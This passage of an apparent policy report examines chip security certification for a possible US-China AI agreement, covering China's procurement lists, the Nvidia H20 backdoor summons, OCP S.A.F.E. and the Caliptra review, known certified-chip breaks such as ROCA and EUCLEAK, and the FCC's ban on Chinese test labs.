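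Cambricon, one of China's best-known AI chipmakers, was missing, but this does not mean that its chips failed. Tom's Hardware relays an anonymous source's comment that companies can choose whether to submit products. Cambricon had already appeared on a separate state procurement list in December 2025.

CNITSEC published another list on 20 September, according to *银河麒麟高级服务器操作系统V11 SP1通过安全可靠测评II级评定* (2026), an operating-system maker's announcement on 中华网. The list puts Huawei's newer Ascend 950 at Level II and Baidu's Kunlunxin M100 at Level I. No AI chip has reached Level III, but three general-purpose processors did in the same round.

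*从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (陶, 2026), a commentary on the September results, says the current criteria include whether the key steps of design, development and production took place in China, whether the maker has the necessary intellectual property rights, and whether it can keep up supplies. Makers must also disclose known risks. The commentary suggests that two Level II processors might struggle to reach a higher level because they use x86, a processor architecture their makers license from abroad.

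Foreign chips are therefore unlikely to pass. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2024 that Beijing's procurement guidance would phase Intel and AMD processors out of government computers, and every AI chip on the lists so far is Chinese. A good grade doesn't guarantee sales either. Huawei's HarmonyOS missed one of the largest government shortlists for desktop operating systems even though it had the top rating (Li 2026, *Huawei HarmonyOS misses China government OS shortlist despite top security rating*).

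China has a defensible reason for these criteria. The United States has repeatedly cut off its chip supplies, and a buyer who fears another embargo should care where a chip comes from. But "secure" seems to mean mostly that a foreign government cannot interrupt the supply or tamper with the product. The public descriptions do not mention testing whether an attacker could extract a key from the chip with its owner's help. The United States would want to know whether that attack works, and a high score for domestic production would show only that every production step took place where US officials could not observe it.

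### Nvidia's H20 and the demand for proof

The H20 is an AI accelerator that Nvidia designed for China, with performance reduced to comply with US export rules. The US government effectively banned it in April 2025 and reversed the decision in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the chip.

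The CAC gave its reasons in a short statement, reported in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It said that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips and that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. The CAC required Nvidia to explain itself and submit supporting material. Ten days earlier, the Ministry of State Security had warned the public that some foreign makers might deliberately build back doors into their chips and use them to collect data or switch on cameras and microphones.

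The statement relied mainly on the inference that if Congress wanted such features and Nvidia could build them, they might already be in the H20. It cited no laboratory test, suspicious circuit or known flaw. The inference is weak evidence about the H20, but the concern was not absurd. The Chip Security Act, then before Congress, would have required location verification, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended exploring it. These proposals were meant to stop chips from being smuggled into China, but they also gave Beijing a reason to distrust the chips Nvidia sold there legally.

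Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and expanded on its denial in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that hackers could also use any hidden control they discovered. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the NSA promoted in 1993 and in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia also distinguished a permanent hardware control from optional software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. That distinction has become harder to maintain since November 2026, when the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to run its tracking software.

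The summons carried little legal weight. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty, and that the company's likely fines would have been no more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. The CAC opened one into Micron, an American memory chip maker, on 31 March 2023, and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed the review. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying Micron's products, and other Chinese companies grew cautious. The CAC cited serious security problems but published no technical details, so outsiders could not judge whether it had found a flaw or was retaliating for US export controls.

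Nvidia's problems continued without a formal review. Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Some foreign observers saw these steps as support for Huawei or as leverage in trade talks. Chinese buyers also had reason to feel slighted, because American officials had publicly justified H20 sales by saying the chip was far from Nvidia's best. All of these motives could have coexisted with a sincere fear of back doors.

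In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling the H200 in China. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) dates new US export rules to the previous day, so American policy probably mattered at least as much to this decision as Chinese suspicion.

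Neither the CAC nor Nvidia appears to have published the material that Nvidia submitted, and it is unclear whether the regulator reached a conclusion about the H20. It is also hard to see what evidence would have satisfied the regulator, since neither a FIPS 140-3 certificate nor a GB/T 18336 evaluation would have ruled out a hidden function. The full design files would have been better evidence, but US export controls cover advanced chip technology as well as the chips themselves, so Nvidia would probably have needed the US government's permission to share them.

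## The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. firmware reviews

The main certification regimes described so far all have a government agency at the top, but the large cloud companies have helped build a scheme without one. In October 2023 the Open Compute Project (OCP), a nonprofit through which data centre operators and their suppliers share designs and standards, launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme. An independent company reads a device's source code, the maker chooses what to fix, and the reviewer signs a short report about one exact version of the firmware. The product does not pass or fail, which might suit two rival states because each could use the reviewer's findings without accepting the other's verdict.

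### Why cloud companies wanted one audit

Cloud companies buy processors, drives and network cards from hundreds of makers, and the firmware in any of these devices may contain flaws. IOActive's *A SAFE Journey to Selling Devices to Cloud and Datacenter Providers* (2023), written by a former security chief in Microsoft's cloud business, describes how Microsoft used to check them. Its staff or outside testers examined each important device, and the company bought it only after a clean report. No maker the author dealt with got security right within three attempts. Microsoft could not keep up with thousands of devices whose firmware kept changing, and makers had to meet separate but overlapping demands from each large customer.

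When the Open Compute Project launched S.A.F.E., it said that often only some customers saw an audit's results, and that a single review at the time of purchase missed any flaws that later updates introduced. Makers were also reluctant to let customers read their source code, partly for competitive reasons. Under S.A.F.E., the maker shows its code to one reviewer, and every customer can read the same short report.

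Alex Matrosov, head of the firmware security company Binarly, told Dark Reading in *OCP Launches SAFE to Standardize Firmware Audits* that manual code reviews are hard to scale and depend heavily on who does them. He said the industry needed automation more than another audit process.

### Who approves the reviewers

The device vendor chooses and hires a security review provider from an approved list. The OCP community writes the review checklists and the criteria for reviewers. The *OCP S.A.F.E* page lists two people from Google and one from Microsoft as contacts.

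A company that wants to become a reviewer first assesses itself against the public criteria. The OCP Foundation and the project's leaders then check this assessment, and the company signs agreements and pays fees, according to Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*. Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group had qualified at the launch. By June 2026 there were ten reviewers, according to ivision (2026), which had just become one.

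This is a lighter check than the accreditation of a Common Criteria or FIPS 140-3 laboratory. The first reviewers also helped write the rules. IOActive's *Introduction & Importance of OCP S.A.F.E* (2026) credits one of the company's directors as co-creator of the requirements for reviewers, and NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) says the company helped define the testing methods. These companies may well have been the best choice for that work, but a foreign government would see a small group qualifying under rules they had helped write.

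No government backs the reviewers or their results. The reviews matter in practice because customers require them. For example, according to Microsoft's *UEFI* page, other companies that want Microsoft to sign their start-up firmware for PCs must obtain a S.A.F.E. review every year, and another immediately after a major code change. The updated *Microsoft UEFI Signing Requirements* (kevintremblay, 2021) took effect on 20 October 2025. An American company's power to demand a review would probably reassure a Chinese ministry only slightly more than an American agency's would.

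### From source code to short-form report

*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the reviewer's side. The review begins with a threat model, an account of who might attack the device and how. If the maker has no threat model, the reviewer writes one. The maker supplies design documents, circuit diagrams and source code, and its engineers are available to answer questions.

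The review can have up to three scopes, each building on the one before. The descriptions in the table draw on Kondziela and colleagues and on *Open Compute Project*, a page by Tetrel, another approved reviewer.

| Scope | What the reviewer examines | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything an attacker can reach from outside the chip, such as debug ports, external memory and the connection to the host computer | The firmware mishandles a malformed command |
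| 2 | The boundaries between components inside the device | One processor can take over another that should be isolated from it |
| 3 | Physical attacks | A disturbance to the power supply makes the chip skip a security check |

A treaty partner would need Scope 3, because the chip's owner is the main suspect. *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains* describes the attacker assumed at this level as well funded, with a sophisticated laboratory. But the maker can choose a lower scope if its customers don't ask for more. Keysight, a testing company that also conducts these reviews, says even Scope 3 does not require destructive testing of every product, because reviewers can judge many protections from the hardware design and simulations. S.A.F.E. rates hardware weaknesses with a points system modelled on the smart-card scale described earlier, which might help two states compare results.

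The reviewer gives the maker a confidential report on everything it found. The maker fixes some or all of the problems, and the reviewer tests the fixes. The reviewer then produces a short-form report if the maker asks for it. The maker must have this report published in OCP's public repository to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement, but it can forgo endorsement and keep the whole review secret. The public therefore sees mostly the reviews that makers were willing to publish. The reviewer's one safeguard is that it can refuse to issue a report if the maker withheld necessary information.

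The short-form report is a small file containing:

- hashes (fingerprints) of the reviewed firmware;
- a list of any security issues that remain;
- details identifying the maker and the reviewer.

The reviewer signs the file cryptographically, so buyers can detect any later change. The reports originally used JSON, a text format that both people and software can read. Keysight says the reports are moving to CBOR, a compact binary format that makes it easier to check many of them automatically.

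A buyer can use the hash to check a device. As the device starts, its root of trust computes and signs a hash of the firmware it is loading. The buyer's server checks the signature, then looks for the same hash in a short-form report. Bryankel (2023) argues in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* that this removes the need to trust any single organisation, because the reviewer is independent of both the maker and the cloud company.

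Repackaging a firmware file changes its hash even if the program inside stays the same, so the file's hash may not match the one the chip measures. Keysight reports that S.A.F.E. is therefore giving more weight to hashes of the firmware as it runs. A more serious problem is that the buyer still depends on the root of trust, which the maker could design to send the expected hash whatever firmware the chip is running.

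Unlike Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3, a S.A.F.E. review does not end in a pass or a fail. A short-form report that lists ten unresolved issues is as valid as one that lists none, and each buyer decides what it can tolerate. In January 2026, OCP introduced a companion list of minimum requirements called S.O.L.I.D. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, the root of trust in an accelerator must protect against induced faults and against leaking secrets through side channels such as power consumption. The maker declares which requirements its device meets, and the S.A.F.E. reviewer checks the declaration. A device that misses a requirement does not automatically fail, and the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway.

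### The review of Caliptra

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded for data centre chips, including AI accelerators. It runs the usual start-up checks and also signs statements about what the chip has loaded. Microsoft hired NCC Group to review version 0.9 in August and September 2023. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023) published the detailed results, which makers normally keep private, in *Caliptra Security Assessment*.

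Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the firmware. They examined the permanent start-up code built into the chip, the first replaceable program it loads, and the firmware that provides Caliptra's services. The hardware design was outside the formal scope, although they consulted it and briefly checked the circuits that verify signatures. Caliptra's developers wrote the firmware in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, but hundreds of passages switched off some of Rust's protections. The consultants did not have time to read everything and concentrated on those passages that an attacker could reach from outside.

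They reported 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 purely informational.

One high-risk flaw could have let an attacker run malicious firmware. Caliptra hashed new firmware with a circuit that the rest of the chip could also use. A lock was supposed to stop both from using it at once. But Caliptra's check that it held the lock was not a single, uninterruptible step, and Caliptra could read the circuit's result even when the rest of the chip held the lock. A malicious chip could therefore get Caliptra to approve a clean copy of the firmware and then run a different one, which is the kind of substitution that buyers compare hashes to rule out.

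The other high-risk flaw affected signatures. Caliptra derives signing keys from a branching record of what the chip has loaded. An attacker who added a branch could change the key that another branch used. If this happened after Caliptra had issued a certificate for the old key, the next signature would not match the certificate. In location verification, a chip's legitimate reply would then fail the landmark's check.

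The part of the review most relevant to an AI agreement concerns fault injection, in which an attacker makes the chip skip an instruction, for example by briefly disturbing its power supply. Caliptra defended against this with a counter. A protected function added one to the counter when it ran, and the code that called it then subtracted one. If the counter did not return to its starting value, the chip had skipped something and would stop. Random delays made the attack harder to time.

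Only the permanent start-up code used this defence, and only for functions the developers had remembered to mark. It also did not protect values read from memory, such as the setting that records whether debug access is on. While retesting the fixes in October, the consultants found that the code read some critical values twice as a precaution, but always with the same delay between the two readings, so an attacker who could disturb one could probably disturb both.

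By 13 October, Caliptra's developers had fixed 25 of the 26 findings and accepted the risk of the last, which was informational. But Kisliakov and colleagues warned that software defences only reduce an attacker's success rate, and that somebody who has the device for long enough can keep trying. They recommended sensors or other hardware protections. A chip's owner has unlimited access to it, so the corrected firmware was not good evidence that Caliptra could resist its owner.

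The consultants also found that Caliptra, at the time, relied on another part of the chip to load its firmware. Caliptra could check the firmware it received, but could not verify the firmware of the component that delivered it. The security of the whole chip would therefore depend on how each maker integrated Caliptra. Tetrel and other reviewers now offer separate audits of finished products whose makers want to use the Caliptra trademark.

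The 2023 review is also old. A newer hardware design, version 2.1, came out in October 2025, according to the CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts the project. The group's presentation on the project (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) describes Caliptra simply as "OCP SAFE Audited". IOActive mentions continuing work on Caliptra, so reviewers may have examined later versions. A treaty partner should still ask which firmware hash the label refers to.

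### Later reviews

Most of the later S.A.F.E. reviews that companies have publicised cover ordinary data centre equipment. AMI, a firmware company, completed reviews of two open-source products in 2024. Design & Reuse's *Keysight Enables SK hynix to Achieve Top-Tier OCP S.A.F.E. Evaluation* (2025) describes a review of a solid-state drive.

Bryankel reported in October 2023 that AMD was among the first companies to prototype a short-form report, for its MI300X AI accelerators. It is unclear whether AMD went on to publish a complete review, whether the prototype covered physical attacks, or whether any Chinese maker or reviewer has taken part. OCP's published steps for joining include membership, agreements and fees, but nothing about nationality.

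### Two reviewers and one fingerprint

S.A.F.E. has two features that rival states could use. Its reports identify firmware by a hash, which can be checked against the firmware on a chip at any time. And when the firmware is open source, as Caliptra's is, a laboratory in Beijing can repeat the review without permission. But the maker chooses the reviewer, sets the scope and decides whether to share the result, and a treaty partner could not leave those choices to a company in the other state.

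An agreement could keep the method but take these choices away from the maker. For example, if American-designed accelerators in Chinese data centres reported their location, Washington and Beijing would each choose a review company.

1. The maker fixes one version of the source code and lets both reviewers read all of it.
2. Each reviewer separately builds the firmware from that source and computes its hash.
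3. If the hashes agree, each reviewer signs a short-form report containing the hash and the issues it found.
4. The landmark servers accept a location report only if the chip's signed firmware hash appears in both reviewers' reports.

The second step matters because two reviewers who only hashed a file from the maker would not know whether it was built from the source code they had read. The step also requires care, because build tools often insert dates or file names that change the hash. British examiners of Huawei's equipment struggled to match built software to its source.

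If the hashes agree, the maker cannot have shown clean code to one reviewer and different code to the other, and neither government could later claim that its reviewer had examined another version. The reviewers could disagree about how serious each issue was, but the two states would need a rule about which issues rule out a version. They could negotiate a list of minimum requirements, as OCP did with S.O.L.I.D.

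However, two reviewers may not report many more flaws than one. Suppose each has a 70% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If they work independently and report everything they notice, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. But the reviewer chosen by Beijing might keep quiet about a weakness that would let a Chinese owner extract the location key, and the reviewer chosen by Washington might keep quiet about a function that spied on Chinese users. Only one reviewer has a clear reason to report each of these flaws, so the chance falls to 70%.

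The arrangement is still useful, because each state has a reviewer looking for what that state fears most. It would be more lopsided for Chinese-designed chips in China. The United States would depend almost entirely on its own reviewer to find ways of cheating, and the Chinese reviewer's signature would mainly confirm that both reviewers had seen the same code.

### What the two signatures would not cover

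The hash identifies the firmware but not the circuits that run it, which a factory could have altered. The permanent start-up code is especially hard to verify because it takes the first measurement itself. Both reviewers could read that code and find it sound without knowing whether a given chip contains it. Someone would also have to examine installed chips.

Updates would cause delays here too. The Caliptra review took just over eight weeks including the retest, which is much faster than the 29 months for the H100's FIPS 140-3 validation but still too slow for monthly firmware releases. Reviewers can limit themselves to the changes, which should be much quicker, but either state could still delay an update by withholding its reviewer's signature. China might do so if the update fixed a weakness it was exploiting. Exempting urgent fixes from review would avoid the delay, but an unreviewed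 version might need only a few minutes to copy out a key.

Access to proprietary code may be the hardest problem. IOActive promises to protect its clients' source code, and a maker that doubts this can hire another reviewer. But the maker could not replace a reviewer chosen by Beijing, and the earlier worries about Chinese intelligence and US export controls would apply. Chinese makers would have similar fears about a reviewer chosen by Washington. The two states could require reviewers to work on the maker's premises without taking copies, or agree to use reviewers from a third country.

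They could also require the governance feature to be open source. This would be practical for a small root of trust like Caliptra, whose code is already public. But the reviewers would also have to confirm that the rest of the accelerator could not bypass the feature, which would require seeing at least some of the maker's private firmware and hardware design.

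## Certified chips that were later found to be flawed

A certification scheme's value depends partly on how often its examiners miss a serious flaw. Nobody publishes that rate, but some chips with demanding certificates have later turned out to be weak. The table compares three well-known cases, drawing mainly on papers by the people who found the flaws: *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues) for ROCA, *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019), and *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024).

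| | ROCA (2017) | TPM-FAIL (2019) | EUCLEAK (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed part | Infineon's library for generating RSA keys | Signing functions in an STMicroelectronics chip and in Intel firmware | Infineon's library for ECDSA signatures |
| Certificates | Common Criteria EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 | EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 for the STMicroelectronics chip | Common Criteria with AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 |
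| Time unnoticed | About five years or more | Unclear; the chip's certificate dates from 2018 | About 14 years |
| Reach | At least tens of millions of devices | Hundreds of thousands of computers | Probably every Infineon security chip that used the library |
| What an attacker needed | The public key and a lot of computing | Thousands of timed signatures | A few minutes with the opened device, and equipment costing about €10,000 |

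(A plus sign after an EAL means that the product also met some requirements from higher levels.)

### Weak keys from Infineon's chips

An RSA key pair starts with two large secret primes, and the public key contains their product. The keys are secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product, so a chip should choose the primes at random. Infineon's library built them from a formula instead, probably because this was faster on a small chip. The formula could produce only a tiny fraction of the possible primes. For example, each prime in a 512-bit key was 256 bits long but contained only 99 bits of randomness.

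As a result, anyone with the public key could calculate the private key for several common key lengths. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing, and half that on average. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* puts the average effort at about a month on 600 processors. If a location feature had used such keys, someone with the landmarks' register of public keys could have forged reports from 10,000 chips for about $200 million, without touching the chips.

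It is unclear why the evaluations missed the flaw. Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon supplied the library only in compiled form, even for certification. But laboratories normally see source code at EAL5, and Roche says they have access to Infineon's. The laboratories could have found the flaw even without the source code. The researchers had neither the source code nor the compiled code, and became suspicious because the chips' keys were less evenly distributed than random keys should be. They also criticise giving a product a better attack-potential rating when its design is secret, since secrecy delays the discovery of flaws.

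Nemec and colleagues found the weak keys on the identity cards of 55% of about 130,000 randomly chosen Estonian citizens and in ten of 41 laptops, but on none of 13 payment cards, six of which contained Infineon chips. According to *ROCA*, the CRoCS research group's disclosure page, Microsoft, Google, HP and others issued updates or advice. But smart cards usually keep the library in permanent memory, where nobody can correct it.

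An earlier warning came in 2013, when Bernstein and other cryptographers reported breaking 184 keys from Taiwanese government smart cards. The manufacturer had advertised the cards as meeting strict certification standards, but their random-number generators fell far short of those standards.

### Timing leaks in security chips for computers

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a root of trust for an ordinary computer. It should take the same time to sign a message regardless of the secret numbers it uses. STMicroelectronics' chip signed slightly faster when the random number for a signature began with several zeros. Moghimi and colleagues used these differences to recover a private key after timing fewer than 40,000 signatures. They needed only about 1,300 for Intel's version, which runs as firmware on a processor inside the chipset. They also recovered a key from the Intel version over a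 local network, so an attacker did not always need physical access to the device.

This failure is harder to excuse than ROCA because the laboratory passed the chip even though the protection profile for TPMs explicitly requires resistance to timing attacks. Perhaps the laboratory timed too few signatures or measured them too imprecisely. Within four months, STMicroelectronics had a corrected chip ready for the researchers to test.

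Timing leaks are particularly dangerous for location verification because the owner controls the equipment around the root of trust and can time its signatures more accurately than any landmark can. The distance calculation may need a minimum signing time, but this would not prevent such a leak. The protection profile would also have to require that the signing time not depend on the key or the random number, and specify how many signatures the laboratory must time.

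### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

EUCLEAK also came from a calculation whose duration depended on a secret number, but an attacker had to measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions from close up. Infineon had tried to disguise the secret number by multiplying it by a random one, but the random number was too short to hide it properly. Roche demonstrated the attack on a smart card and on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. Two other Infineon products showed the same leak. Infineon did not clearly confirm or deny that all its chips with the library were vulnerable. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes later work by NCC Group to reproduce the result.

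Chips containing the library went through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, all at the two highest levels of attack resistance. If each evaluation had independently had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been less than 2%. So either each evaluation's chance was much smaller than 5% or, more plausibly, the evaluations were not independent. Roche believes that nobody had publicly attacked this type of calculation before, and quotes a 2020 paper in which it was considered safe. Laboratories that learn from the same literature are likely to miss the same flaws, and American and Chinese reviewers might miss some of them too.

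The laboratories had a clue: the duration of the calculation varied visibly, which Roche found surprising in such a sensitive operation. But he needed two years of intermittent work to turn it into an attack, far longer than a laboratory normally spends on one chip. The DSC-iTC profile for roots of trust requires only AVA_VAN.1, so a laboratory using it would search much less thoroughly than the ones that missed EUCLEAK.

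Once someone has developed such an attack, repeating it can be easy. If opening and measuring a chip took half an hour, ten teams working around the clock could collect the data from 10,000 chips in about three weeks. They would still have to calculate each key. This took Roche about a day, but he thought better software could do it in under an hour.

### Matching certificates with known vulnerabilities

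Individual cases cannot show how common such flaws are. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, who built the sec-certs database, have therefore studied certificates in bulk. Two of them also helped discover ROCA.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) covers 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them active. The researchers' software extracts each product's name, maker and version, then looks for the same product in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. When the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

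The software matched 684 certificates to a product in the database, and 362 of these had at least one known vulnerability, which is 7% of all the certificates and 53% of the matched ones. The 7% is probably too low, because it includes no flaws in unmatched products. The 53% is probably too high, because the database often lists a product only after somebody has reported a flaw in it.

About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Laboratories may not have overlooked them, since the maker may have fixed the certified version without the database recording the fix. But some makers were slow. One issued an update three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before the certificate.

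Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether higher assurance levels went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities while a certificate was valid. The table gives some of their correlations. A value of −1 would mean that higher levels always went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Assurance measure | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with their average severity |
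|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Resistance to attack (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |

Products with higher certification levels had less severe vulnerabilities but hardly fewer of them. The correlation with severity is moderate (−0.34) and accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the rankings. Certification may not be the cause, because makers may seek higher levels mainly for simpler products or ones they have already built carefully.

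The statistics are of little use for judging roots of trust, because the researchers left out smart cards, the certified products most like them. The database contained only two distinct flaws in certified smart cards, one of them ROCA, and the industry rarely reports flaws to it. The statistics also cover only Common Criteria, although the software collects FIPS 140 certificates too. The software cannot determine whether a flaw lies in the part of a product that the laboratory examined.

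### The case for certification

Laboratories keep their findings confidential, so outsiders cannot count the flaws that laboratories found and makers corrected before certification. Few certified security chips have a publicly known break, and those breaks took experts a lot of work. Roche still recommends using a device affected by EUCLEAK over one with no security chip at all. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* rates the flaw's severity in its own login device at 4.9 out of 10, because an attacker needs physical possession of the device, special equipment and advanced skills. STMicroelectronics states that EUCLEAK does not affect its chips with certificates covering side-channel attacks, because those chips do the same calculation in constant time. Ansper (2017) pointed out in a talk on ROCA that certificates never promised security against all known and unknown threats.

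These points should reassure a YubiKey owner more than a treaty partner, whose main suspect is the chip's owner.

Certification is more clearly useful after a flaw is found, because its public documents help trace the affected products. Roche used them to identify the chip families that probably contained the faulty library. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's BSI apparently had the flaw and had to be recertified with updated software. Moghimi and colleagues had named one certificate for a vulnerable chip, while Janovsky and colleagues found six by following references between documents.

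The documents can also help explain a flaw. In another 2019 case, known as Minerva, a certified library offered both secure functions and faster ones without protection against side-channel attacks. A card maker probably used the faster ones by mistake.

But tracing can fail when it is most urgent. In June 2017 a confidential memo warned EU governments about ROCA and named two vulnerable products. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library, and its government did not learn they were affected until early September, shortly before elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by requiring every certificate to list the exact libraries in the chip, but it would also need a plan for chips that nobody can repair.

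### Accidental and planted flaws

ROCA, TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK all appear to have been accidents. A planted flaw is one inserted on purpose, either as a hidden function or as a weakness that looks like a mistake, and it can be identical to an accidental one. Infineon's formula for primes resembles a published method but uses a fixed number where that method picks a random one. An engineer trying to save time or a saboteur could have made this change. Nemec and colleagues describe the weakness as inadvertent, and nothing public suggests sabotage, but the formula alone can't show whether the change was deliberate.

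Laboratories that miss accidental flaws will probably miss even more planted ones. ROCA left a pattern in every key, and the other two flaws caused measurable differences in timing, but a saboteur can run the laboratories' usual tests in advance and alter the design until it passes. The saboteur can also choose a weakness that only someone with a secret number can exploit, as with Dual_EC_DRBG, so outside researchers are less likely to find it.

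A little more optimism is justified because the record comes largely from laboratories that were paid by the makers and had limited time. A rival's engineers would have a stronger motive to find flaws and could spend years looking. Roche succeeded without the source code, so a well-funded team with the code might do much better.

A review that finds no flaw may do little to reassure a rival state. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other side has planted a flaw. If its review would find such a flaw half the time, finding nothing should lower its estimate to 11%. If the review would find one only a tenth of the time, the estimate should fall only to 18%.

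Nemec and colleagues suggest having several independent components create and use a key together, a precaution that works against both kinds of flaw. An accelerator could contain one root of trust from each state, each holding part of the location key, and produce a valid signature only when both took part. A weakness like ROCA in one would then not reveal the whole key. However, the two would have to use different libraries, and signing together would probably take longer, which could loosen the distance limit.

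## The United States ends recognition of Chinese test laboratories

On 29 October 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, voted to stop accepting test results from any laboratory in China. This is the most direct recent case of either state refusing to recognise the other's tests. The decision covers the radio and electronics tests that many devices must pass before being sold in the United States. The laboratories check, for example, that a phone does not interfere with other radio equipment or expose its user to too much radio energy. They do not look for back doors or try to extract keys, so only some of the dispute applies to AI chips.

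### How a device gets FCC approval

A laboratory measures a device's radio emissions and writes a report, which a telecommunications certification body reviews before deciding whether to approve the device. The FCC decides which laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies to recognise. There were 706 recognised laboratories and bodies in May 2025, according to Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal FCC Says* (2025).

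The certification bodies must also refuse equipment on the FCC's Covered List, which names products and companies, such as Huawei, that the US government considers a national security risk. This mostly means checking who made the device.

Chinese laboratories supplied measurements under this system, but no organisation in China decided whether to certify the equipment. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026) counts 39 recognised certification bodies, 23 of them in the United States and 16 in seven countries that have mutual recognition agreements with it. Some of these agreements cover only test data, while others also cover approvals. Rival states could likewise accept each other's measurements but make the certification decisions themselves.

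### From open recognition to a ban

| Date | What the FCC decided | Laboratories in China |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | To recognise laboratories only in the United States and countries with a mutual recognition agreement | None had recognition |
| 2015 | To recognise accredited laboratories in other countries too, under a change adopted in 2014 | They came to do most of the testing |
| 22 May 2025 | To bar laboratories that foreign adversary governments, or companies on various US blacklists, own, control or direct | 23 lost recognition or failed to get it by April 2026 |
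| 30 April 2026 | To propose ending recognition in every country without a reciprocal agreement, and to speed up some reviews for devices tested elsewhere | The rest kept their recognition |
| 29 October 2026 | To adopt the ban, with effect from 1 December 2028 | All will lose recognition |

According to the FCC, American laboratories tested only 3.6% of newly approved devices in 2024, and laboratories in countries with agreements tested another 12.5%. *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) reports, using agency data, that laboratories in China tested more than 82% in 2025 and American laboratories about 4%. If the number of new devices stays the same, laboratories outside China will have to test more than five times as many as they do now.

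The 2025 rule counted even a 10% stake in a laboratory's shares or votes as control. The 23 laboratories it affected included one run by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Three others appear to have been joint ventures between CCIC, a Chinese state inspection group, and testing companies from the United States, Canada and Germany. A laboratory owned jointly by the US and Chinese governments would also have failed the ownership test, although rival states might want such a laboratory to examine AI chips.

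The FCC said in 2026 that a substantial majority of China-based laboratories were still testing for the American market (Ma, 2026, *US FCC plan to bar Chinese testing labs*). *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, puts the number of laboratories barred at "several dozen", which is higher than the FCC's own count in April.

The FCC had decided in May 2025 not to exclude all laboratories in countries without agreements, because it thought the ownership rule reduced the security risk. It reopened the question in April 2026 and also asked about milder measures, such as a $20,000 fee for each device tested in such a country. In October the commissioners voted unanimously for the full ban. The ban applies based on a laboratory's location, so even an American company's laboratory in Shenzhen will lose its recognition.

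### The FCC's reasons

Laboratories often receive confidential information about a product months before it goes on sale. FCC chair Brendan Carr said after the vote that laboratories could steal intellectual property, disrupt communications networks or let insecure equipment into the country. The Justice Department had also warned the FCC that foreign adversaries could exploit this access to confidential information on a large scale.

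The FCC's main example of copying is weak because nothing in it points to a leak from a test laboratory. The FCC cites a book that describes Apple executives' surprise in April 2018 at how quickly Huawei, Oppo and Vivo had imitated the iPhone X, including its face-recognition unlocking. But the iPhone X had been on sale since the previous November, so these companies could have bought one.

*The FCC Is Trying To Ban Chinese Labs From Testing U.S. Gadgets* (Greenbaum, 2026) notes that the FCC was also concerned about unreliable results. In April the agency promised tougher enforcement against fraudulent test reports and ordered changes to the checks on products already on sale. It is unclear how often Chinese laboratories have submitted false or careless reports, or whether they do so more often than other laboratories.

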